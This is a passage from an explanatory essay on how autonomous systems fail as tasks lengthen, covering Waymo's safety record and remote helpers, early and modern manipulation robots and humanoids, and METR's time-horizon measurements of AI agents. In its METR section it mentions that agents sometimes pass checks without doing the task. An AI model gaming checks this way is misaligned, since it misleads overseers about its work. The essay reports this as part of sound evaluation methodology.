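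Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to judge the injury rate. A company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars injure people more often than human drivers do, but learning whether they kill people more often takes much longer.

Software updates make this harder. Strictly speaking, each new version needs its own safety record, and the old version's miles count towards it only if the update made nothing worse. If Waymo changed its software every six weeks, each version would cover about 15 million miles in California at the company's current pace, enough to show a rate below one failure in five million miles. That is more than enough to assess the risk of injuries, but far from enough for deaths. Companies rely on simulations and on repeating old tests to argue that an update is safe, but these cover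 only the situations someone thought to include.

In September 2026, Waymo reported on 270 million miles its cars had covered without a driver in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, or about 185 instead of the 1,026 expected with human drivers.

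The result for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. In figures up to March, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 47, which implies about three crashes instead of fifty. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, which is still a large improvement. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found a similar reduction, 85% fewer suspected serious injuries according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

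Deaths are still too rare to show how the cars' fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included an empty Waymo.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations about the comparison, because the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its figures don't cover freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, which may also bias the comparison, since an empty car has no occupant to injure. This can't explain most of the gap, because Waymo's cars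 had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on mapped city streets.

### The people who help

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can send its camera images to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software still steers and brakes. A Waymo once tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house, and he made it back up by walking straight at it. After a long pause, it turned partway round, stopped, and drove off up the hill. He infers that a remote worker had picked a spot on the road for it to move to.

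Brooks writes that cars are believed to need remote help every few miles. That probably fits Cruise, whose staff stepped in every two and a half to five miles, according to The New York Times in 2023. Waymo's more recent rate is far lower. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that there were 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. This count would miss any advice that cars get while moving.

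In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one helper for more than forty cars. People therefore do far less of the work than they did at Presto's drive-throughs. Waymo's service has removed most of the labour, but it still falls short of system autonomy because the helpers stand ready to step in. Help per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the need for helpers grows with the distance driven.

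A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars get stuck at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent the team a request for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than the team could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections, and the company suspended the service.

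This common-cause failure disabled both the cars and their human fallback at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less. Brooks compares the confirmation request to a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before putting so many cars on the road. He also worries about earthquakes, when the mobile network may fail and the helpers may have to look after themselves.

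Other people do physical jobs. For example, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open, and tow-truck drivers collect cars that can't move. A taxi driver does such things without anyone counting them as part of driving.

### Late 2026

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo serves 15 US cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In October, Waymo let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa book a ride. Hubbard reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

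People have also been too optimistic about how fast the number of driverless rides would grow. Weekly rides across the country rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek calculated that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 Waymo reported 400,000. A company can copy software to a new car immediately, but to expand it also needs vehicles, depots, permits and passengers.

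The business still loses money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Other ventures account for part of that.

Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year. A month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks puts at 60 cars. Musk also wanted the service running in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but Brooks found it in none of them. In January 2026 Tesla started giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, more than five years after Waymo did so near Phoenix.

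Chinese companies have kept closer to Waymo's pace. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxis, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, the number Waymo had reached six months earlier. These cars also work in limited areas with remote staff on call.

Emergency services have had trouble with driverless taxis from the start. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than fifty cases that year of the cars getting in its way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. Waymo has since trained over 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks sees this as passing some of the work to people who will be too busy to do it in a disaster.

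In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that one recall was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had fixed the software before it filed the notice. The other recall was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and that problem still has no permanent fix.

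By November 2026, Waymo had known for months that its cars had trouble on freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026. In June it recalled almost 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 of its cars had entered freeway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). It changed the software and returned to the freeways at the end of July. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes, none involving a collision or injury. On 6 November a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

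Every driver meets roadworks, but crews lay out their cones, barriers and trucks differently each time, so there may be many rare layouts. By the rule of three, Waymo would also have needed to drive about three times the average distance between the earlier incidents, without another one, to be confident that its update had made them less frequent.

California's vehicle regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Waymo had responded similarly to a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year, restricting where the cars could go while engineers worked on a better solution. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before letting the cars return, the regulator wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency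 vehicles and other hazards. The regulator has given no date for a decision.

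## Robots that handle objects

A robot that tidies a room has to touch almost everything in it, whereas a driverless car should touch only the road. To put a cup back in a cupboard, the robot has to see the cup, work out its own position in the room, plan the steps, move to the table, grasp the cup, and detect when something has gone wrong. Engineers had demonstrated a version of each of these functions by the early 1970s.

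| Function | Early demonstration | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Heinrich Ernst's computer-controlled hand at MIT, 1961 | Blocks to pick up and stack |
| Seeing | Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966 to 1972 | Plain boxes with clear edges |
| Locating itself | Shakey, which counted its wheel turns and corrected the estimate with its camera | Rooms it had a map of |
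| Planning | Shakey | A few kinds of action |
| Moving | Shakey on wheels, and WABOT-1 in Tokyo on legs | Flat floors |
| Detecting failure | Shakey | Errors that showed up in its own description of the room |

Shakey could plan the steps needed to carry out a typed command, such as pushing a certain box into another room. For each action, its program listed what had to be true beforehand and what would be true afterwards, and the planner searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. After each step, another program compared the state of the room with the plan. It repeated the step if a push had missed, and skipped ahead if part of the plan had already been achieved by luck.

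Shakey had no hand, so it could only push things. In 1973 Freddy, a robot in Edinburgh, used a camera and a gripper to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Robots' components seemed to be starting to work together, and forecasts were bold. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

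### Eight tasks in an hour

The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested whether robots could do a whole job in a disaster area. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under 45 minutes, and the others took about 50 and 55.

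DARPA had made the course much easier than it first planned. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight tasks originally proposed survived intact. People also did much of the work by remote control. The Robot Report counted nine people controlling the fourth-place robot, from the German team NimbRo.

Even with this help, most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors. Small differences between the course and the practice sites also caused trouble. KAIST's robot had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another robot fell after a four-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground's height.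 Parts also broke every few hours or, at best, every few days on the Boston Dynamics Atlas that Atkeson's team used, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time.

One failure often led to another. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how the team's robot caught on a piece of debris during its second run. The operators had never practised freeing it, and while they tried, the motors overheated, which made it even harder to free. The hazard rate isn't constant in such a case, because one failure makes another more likely.

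Progress after the competition was slow at first. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs of bomb-disposal tasks. Nineteen succeeded, ten ended in falls, and in four the robot got its legs into a position it couldn't walk out of. The team that came second in 2015 has since made much more progress. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the team's new humanoid going through doors and sorting objects automatically, in tens of seconds and with little attention from an operator.

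### Twelve items from a shelf

Amazon's Picking Challenge, which ran from 2015 to 2017, was a narrower test with no human operators. A robot had to take listed products from a warehouse shelf or put products away. The speeds below for 2016 and 2017 are the number of items handled correctly divided by the time taken.

| Winner | Job | Handled correctly | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical University of Berlin, 2015 | Pick 12 items | 10 | about 30 |
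| Team Delft, 2016 | Pick 12 items from fuller shelves | 9 | 37 |
| Team Delft, 2016 | Put away 12 items | 11 | 92 |
| Team ACRV, 2017 | Put away 16 items, then pick an order; half the products were new to the team | 14 put away, 9 picked | 51 |
| A warehouse worker | A harder version of picking | Nearly all | about 400 |

The 2016 winner, Team Delft, picked items about a fifth faster than the 2015 winner. TechSpot reported that it could handle about 100 items an hour, more than three times as many as the 2015 winner, but that figure matches Team Delft's speed at putting items away, which is easier than picking, while the 2015 figure was for picking. The winner's failure rate rose from one item in six in 2015 to one in four in 2016, but the shelves were harder in 2016.

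The first Amazon Picking Challenge is an unusually clear case of a system failing even though its parts worked. In *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) report that about half of the 26 teams scored nothing, though they had built impressive subsystems. One robot did well in warm-ups, but then an arrangement of products made it twist its wrist until the vacuum hose wound around its arm, because the planning software did not account for the hose. Other teams failed because of last-minute software changes, and one taped an umbrella to its robot to shield the cameras from the hall's lights.

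Three years earlier, Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA challenge, had said in a lecture that grasping was a solved problem. Correll and colleagues reply that this impression came partly from tests with separate objects on a table. On a shelf, the hard part is reaching the object and getting it out.

*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2017 winners had come sixth at picking and fourteenth at putting items away the year before. In response, they spent as much time as possible testing the whole system instead of its parts, and deliberately set up situations that might make it fail.

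### What happens on contact

Why does handling objects punish small errors that a car would survive? A car that is ten centimetres off its line is still in its lane. When a hand meets something solid, an error in position turns into a force. If the arm and the object together have stiffness k, then moving a distance x too far produces a force

F = k × x

Suppose the arm is stiff, with k at 50 newtons per millimetre. If its position is off by two millimetres, it presses on the object with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. That could break a wine glass. With a soft pad that lowers k to one newton per millimetre, the same error produces only two newtons. This is one reason suction cups and rubbery fingers work so well.

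A camera also misses much of what matters, such as whether a box is full or a drawer is locked, and the robot's hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) reports almost flawless recognition of the products. But reflective packaging left gaps in the robot's three-dimensional picture of them, so it often identified an item without determining exactly how it lay.

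Each action also changes the job that remains. Team Delft's robot dropped one product while handling another, and sometimes the items in a bin blocked one another so that it couldn't reach any. Its software treated contact with anything but the target item as a collision to avoid, whereas a person would push the other items aside.

### Trying again

Team Delft's robot had a sensor that showed whether its suction cup was holding anything. If the cup was empty, the software treated the item as having fallen back into the bin and tried again later. As with the laundry machine, retrying helps only with failures that the robot detects and can undo.

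Suppose a robot has to make ten grasps to clear a table, and each succeeds 90% of the time. That is roughly what Morrison's team measured for familiar products without clutter. Let p be the chance that a first attempt succeeds, r the share of failures that leave the object within reach and unbroken, d the share of those that the robot detects, and p2 the chance that a second attempt succeeds. The chance of completing one grasp is then

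s = p + (1 − p) × r × d × p2

and the chance of completing all ten is s^10.

| After a failed grasp | One grasp | Ten grasps |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on without noticing | 90% | 35% |
| It detects 95% of failures and tries once more, with the same 90% chance | 98.6% | 86% |
| The same, but the second attempt works only half the time | 94.8% | 58% |
| As in the second row, but three failures in ten are permanent | 96.0% | 66% |
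| Perfect detection and unlimited attempts, but three failures in ten are permanent | 96.8% | 72% |

A simple sensor and one more attempt raise the robot's success rate from about one table in three to six in seven. Half of that gain disappears if the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first. If some failures are permanent, such as a smashed glass, more attempts cannot raise this robot's success rate above 72%. To exceed that limit, it would have to fail less often or cause less permanent damage when it fails.

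A robot can stop before an error causes damage. In the DARPA finals, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues had their robot estimate unexpected forces on its body and freeze when these suggested it was about to fall, which gave a remote operator time to step in. They report in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* that this worked. Nobody ever had to pick the robot up, but it was slow, and it finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

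### Skills that people don't notice

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years. These skills are therefore highly developed and feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort.

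Moravec's observation is a good reason not to judge robots by a computer's success at exams or chess. It is less useful for predicting when robots will gain a skill, because some of the skills it listed as hard for computers, such as recognising objects and speech, are now routine. Moravec's own dates were too early. In Scientific American in 1999, he forecast that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010 people could buy small disc-shaped robots that vacuumed, but not the larger robots he had forecast.

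In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks gives a more specific reason to expect delay. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already spent decades or longer working out how to record, store and transmit them. Work on microphones and telephones, for example, had established which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done comparable work for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, and other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure force. Yet Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, had announced that they would train their machines largely on videos of people using their hands, which don't record touch or force.

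Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden as evidence that touch matters. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, even though she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He acknowledges a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should not wait for humanoids. The experiment also does not fully support his conclusion, because the woman did light the match, though slowly, using vision and her remaining sensations. A robot that took four times as long as a person might still be useful overnight.

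### Unfamiliar homes

The best evidence against Brooks comes from vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot's motors. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of robots, many of which people were steering. They hope the model will have learned from the internet data what a dirty plate is and where it belongs, and will only need to learn the movements from the recordings.

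In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested such a model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in the sink, collected clothes and tidied beds. With training data from about a hundred places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. It still failed fairly often, but unlike Shakey and the Amazon robots, it could work outside a prepared setting.

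In November 2025 the company reported that a later model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Practice and human corrections had roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks. It takes a little over three such halvings to cut failures tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability.

These robots worked from cameras, with simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch, so Brooks overstated his case if he meant that visual data could produce nothing useful. But folding laundry suits such robots. Benjie Holson, a colleague Brooks quotes, points out that it needs little force and allows errors of one to three centimetres. Holson had also proposed fifteen harder challenges for humanoids, such as using a key or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. Within months, Physical Intelligence had trained its model on several of them,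 and the model succeeded about half the time on average.

Some makers are now adding the touch hardware that Brooks found missing. In July 2026 the Norwegian-American company 1X presented new hands for its humanoid, NEO. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that their sensors measure pressure and the start of a slip, so that the robot can support a falling grape from below instead of squeezing it harder. But Wired learned that engineers had programmed some of the movements in the demonstration beforehand or controlled them remotely. A demonstration of this kind can't show whether a model has learned to use the new hardware.

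### Humanoids for sale

| Robot | Forecast | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Optimus | Elon Musk, July 2024: useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | Tesla expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| 1X's NEO | The company's chief executive, March 2025: tests in a few hundred homes by the end of 2025 | On sale in October 2026 for $20,000, with a human operator |
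| Figure's humanoids | The company's chief executive, early 2025: home tests that year, and possibly 100,000 robots within four years | By November 2025, an eleven-month trial on one job in a BMW factory |

Production is a poor measure of how close Tesla's Optimus robot is to autonomy. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report that Tesla was building several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of them for testing and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in closely supervised areas.

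In October Musk said the AI, mechanical design and reliability of Tesla's Optimus robot were unsolved problems, including whether a robot would wear out after a month of use. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk and one of his engineers named the hand as the hardest part of the hardware. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal. Tesla also has no stream of robot data like the one its cars provide for driving, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks.

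Figure's trial at BMW is better evidence of useful work. The company says its robots loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. The robots did one task at one station, where the parts arrived in a known place, so the trial shows endurance more than versatility. The forearm broke down most often, as it had on Atlas ten years earlier.

Mielnik wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (July 2026) that NEO, a robot meant for homes, would reach American customers late that year and would at first depend on operators. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in October 2025, an operator controlled everything she saw it do, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

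Waymo has one remote helper for more than forty cars, and the helper only gives advice. A humanoid robot that needs a remote operator for every movement takes at least as much human labour as doing the chore directly. 1X accepts this because the operators' movements become training data. That approach may well work, since Physical Intelligence's models learned partly from such recordings. But until each operator can look after several robots, sales will be weak evidence of autonomy.

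### Changing the warehouse

Most successful robots have relied on people rearranging the workplace to suit them, whereas the argument for a humanoid is that it can take over existing jobs without this. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots slide under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker. They navigate by floor markers in an area that people normally stay out of. The robots don't need to open doors, and they don't need to recognise or grasp products because a worker at the edge of the area still picks them. By mid-2025 Amazon had a million robots of various kinds.

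Engineers have also changed the objects. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, until suction became the easiest way to pick the packages up. The rules of the 2017 Amazon contest let each team design its own storage. Morrison's team replaced the shelf with two open boxes, and the jointed arm with a frame that moved its tools in straight lines from above, so the robot rarely had to search for a path around obstacles. Households can make small changes, such as clearing the floor for a robot vacuum cleaner, but few would rebuild their kitchen for a robot.

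Picking and putting away took longer to automate, even in a warehouse built for machines. After the first contest, Correll and colleagues judged that existing or near-future technology could plausibly do this work, but that industrial use would probably still need substantial scientific progress. Ten years later, in May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with force sensors that detect when it touches an item. The company says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the products in its warehouses at a speed comparable to a worker's. Vulcan calls a person when it can't move an item.

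## AI agents: how success falls as tasks get longer

AI agents, which work on computers, can be compared on a common scale of how close they are to autonomy, although robots that handle objects cannot. METR, the research group that also estimated how fast Tesla's cars were improving, introduced the scale in March 2025. It rates an agent by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the agent can complete.

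METR rates an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a person would need to do the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

### From tasks to a curve

METR's collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no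 usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

The agent gets the same instructions and a set of software tools. It usually attempts each task six to eight times in separate runs, and a program marks each run pass or fail. People check suspicious passes, because an agent sometimes passes without doing the task.

METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. If a person needs time t for a task, the agent's chance of success is

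p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that fit the results best. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a logistic curve: as the logarithm of the task length rises, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon for any chance of success:

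horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With those values the curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Because success falls gradually, requiring a somewhat higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal.

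### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, though people often think they refer to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer to the project. Someone who already knows the project might need far less than 12 hours for a task that takes a new employee 12, so METR warns against equating its hours with those of an experienced employee. Its tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

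METR uses "long task" to mean work that can't be split into independent short tasks, such as debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault and remembering earlier attempts helps. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

An agent is still far from autonomous on tasks at its 50% horizon, because it fails half of them and someone has to check its work to find the failures.

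### The trend

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR calculated shorter doubling times for newer models: 131 days (a little over four months) for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
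| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows date from January 2026, when METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The last row includes a March correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the estimates at least as much as such corrections do. On the older collection, GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 18 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

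The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the collection of tasks nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

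In November 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports METR's findings that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

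METR also added open-ended tasks, where progress is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to work that can be checked automatically, and the horizon for work that depends on judgement may be much shorter.

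### How much the figures depend on the analysis

Alexander Barry tested METR's modelling choices one at a time in a note that METR published in March 2026. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to those choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |
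| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min, very uncertain |

In the second row, the 50% horizon falls by a quarter even though the agent does better. The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real agents fail a few of them. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve has to be shallower. A shallower curve is also higher for long tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Failures on trivial tasks can therefore raise an agent's 50% horizon. They lower its 80% horizon, which would nearly double, to over two hours, if the agent passed all the short tasks.

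Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the strongest agents look better than they are.

Most of Barry's changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the horizons stayed within the published intervals. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

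The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times, including failed attempts that METR ignores. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way if the times were systematically wrong, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies the length of every task by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people, because the recorded times would then understate how much harder those tasks are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

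A tenfold increase in the horizon can take more or less progress depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the short end of this range, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may have required less improvement than it appears to on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

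### Other kinds of work

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a 2025 comparison of domains, METR estimated that the best horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about two minutes, while models could do many coding and reasoning tasks of an hour or more. METR suspected that poor tools were part of the reason.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested computer use on 108 longer tasks. Two people had each estimated how long the tasks would take. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between an hour and a half and two and a quarter hours, and none of the 17 longest. With only 17 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 16% would still fail all of them about one time in twenty. If GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon on these tasks at all, it was probably well under 45 minutes. Comparing this with METR's two minutes doesn't show a trend, because the new tasks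 are deliberately hard. Stronger models have also come out since June.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of assistants that work with images and text, measured task length by the number of actions in a reference solution, which avoids the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Across 120 tasks and eight AI models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks of each type to the longest. Longer tasks may also differ in other ways, and *InteractiveWorld* doesn't claim that length itself caused the failures.

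AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own work, in reports such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Results varied widely with the kind of task, as agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

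Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these figures that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He finds that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best model in September is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

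The METR figures in Naam's comparison are reconstructed from scores on other benchmarks, so the ratios are rough. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of the requests at every length are impossible, perhaps because the files an agent needs don't exist, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Naam considers this objection. But a company that wants agents to take over its work has to give them the untidy requests too, so the internal figures are better evidence about autonomy in that company, while METR's are better for comparing models.

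### A half-life for agents

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Forecasters can calculate one from the 50% horizon by assuming a rule for how success falls with task length.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's early results fitted the simplest possible rule quite well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces what happened to the idea. If the hazard rate is constant, each further minute of a task, counted in human time, brings the same risk of failure. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

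S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Success is 50% at h, 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h. This is the product rule with many small, identical steps. An agent with a 12-hour horizon gets through each hour with a probability of 94.4%, and 0.944^12 is one half.

In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose hazard rate changes with age:

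S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

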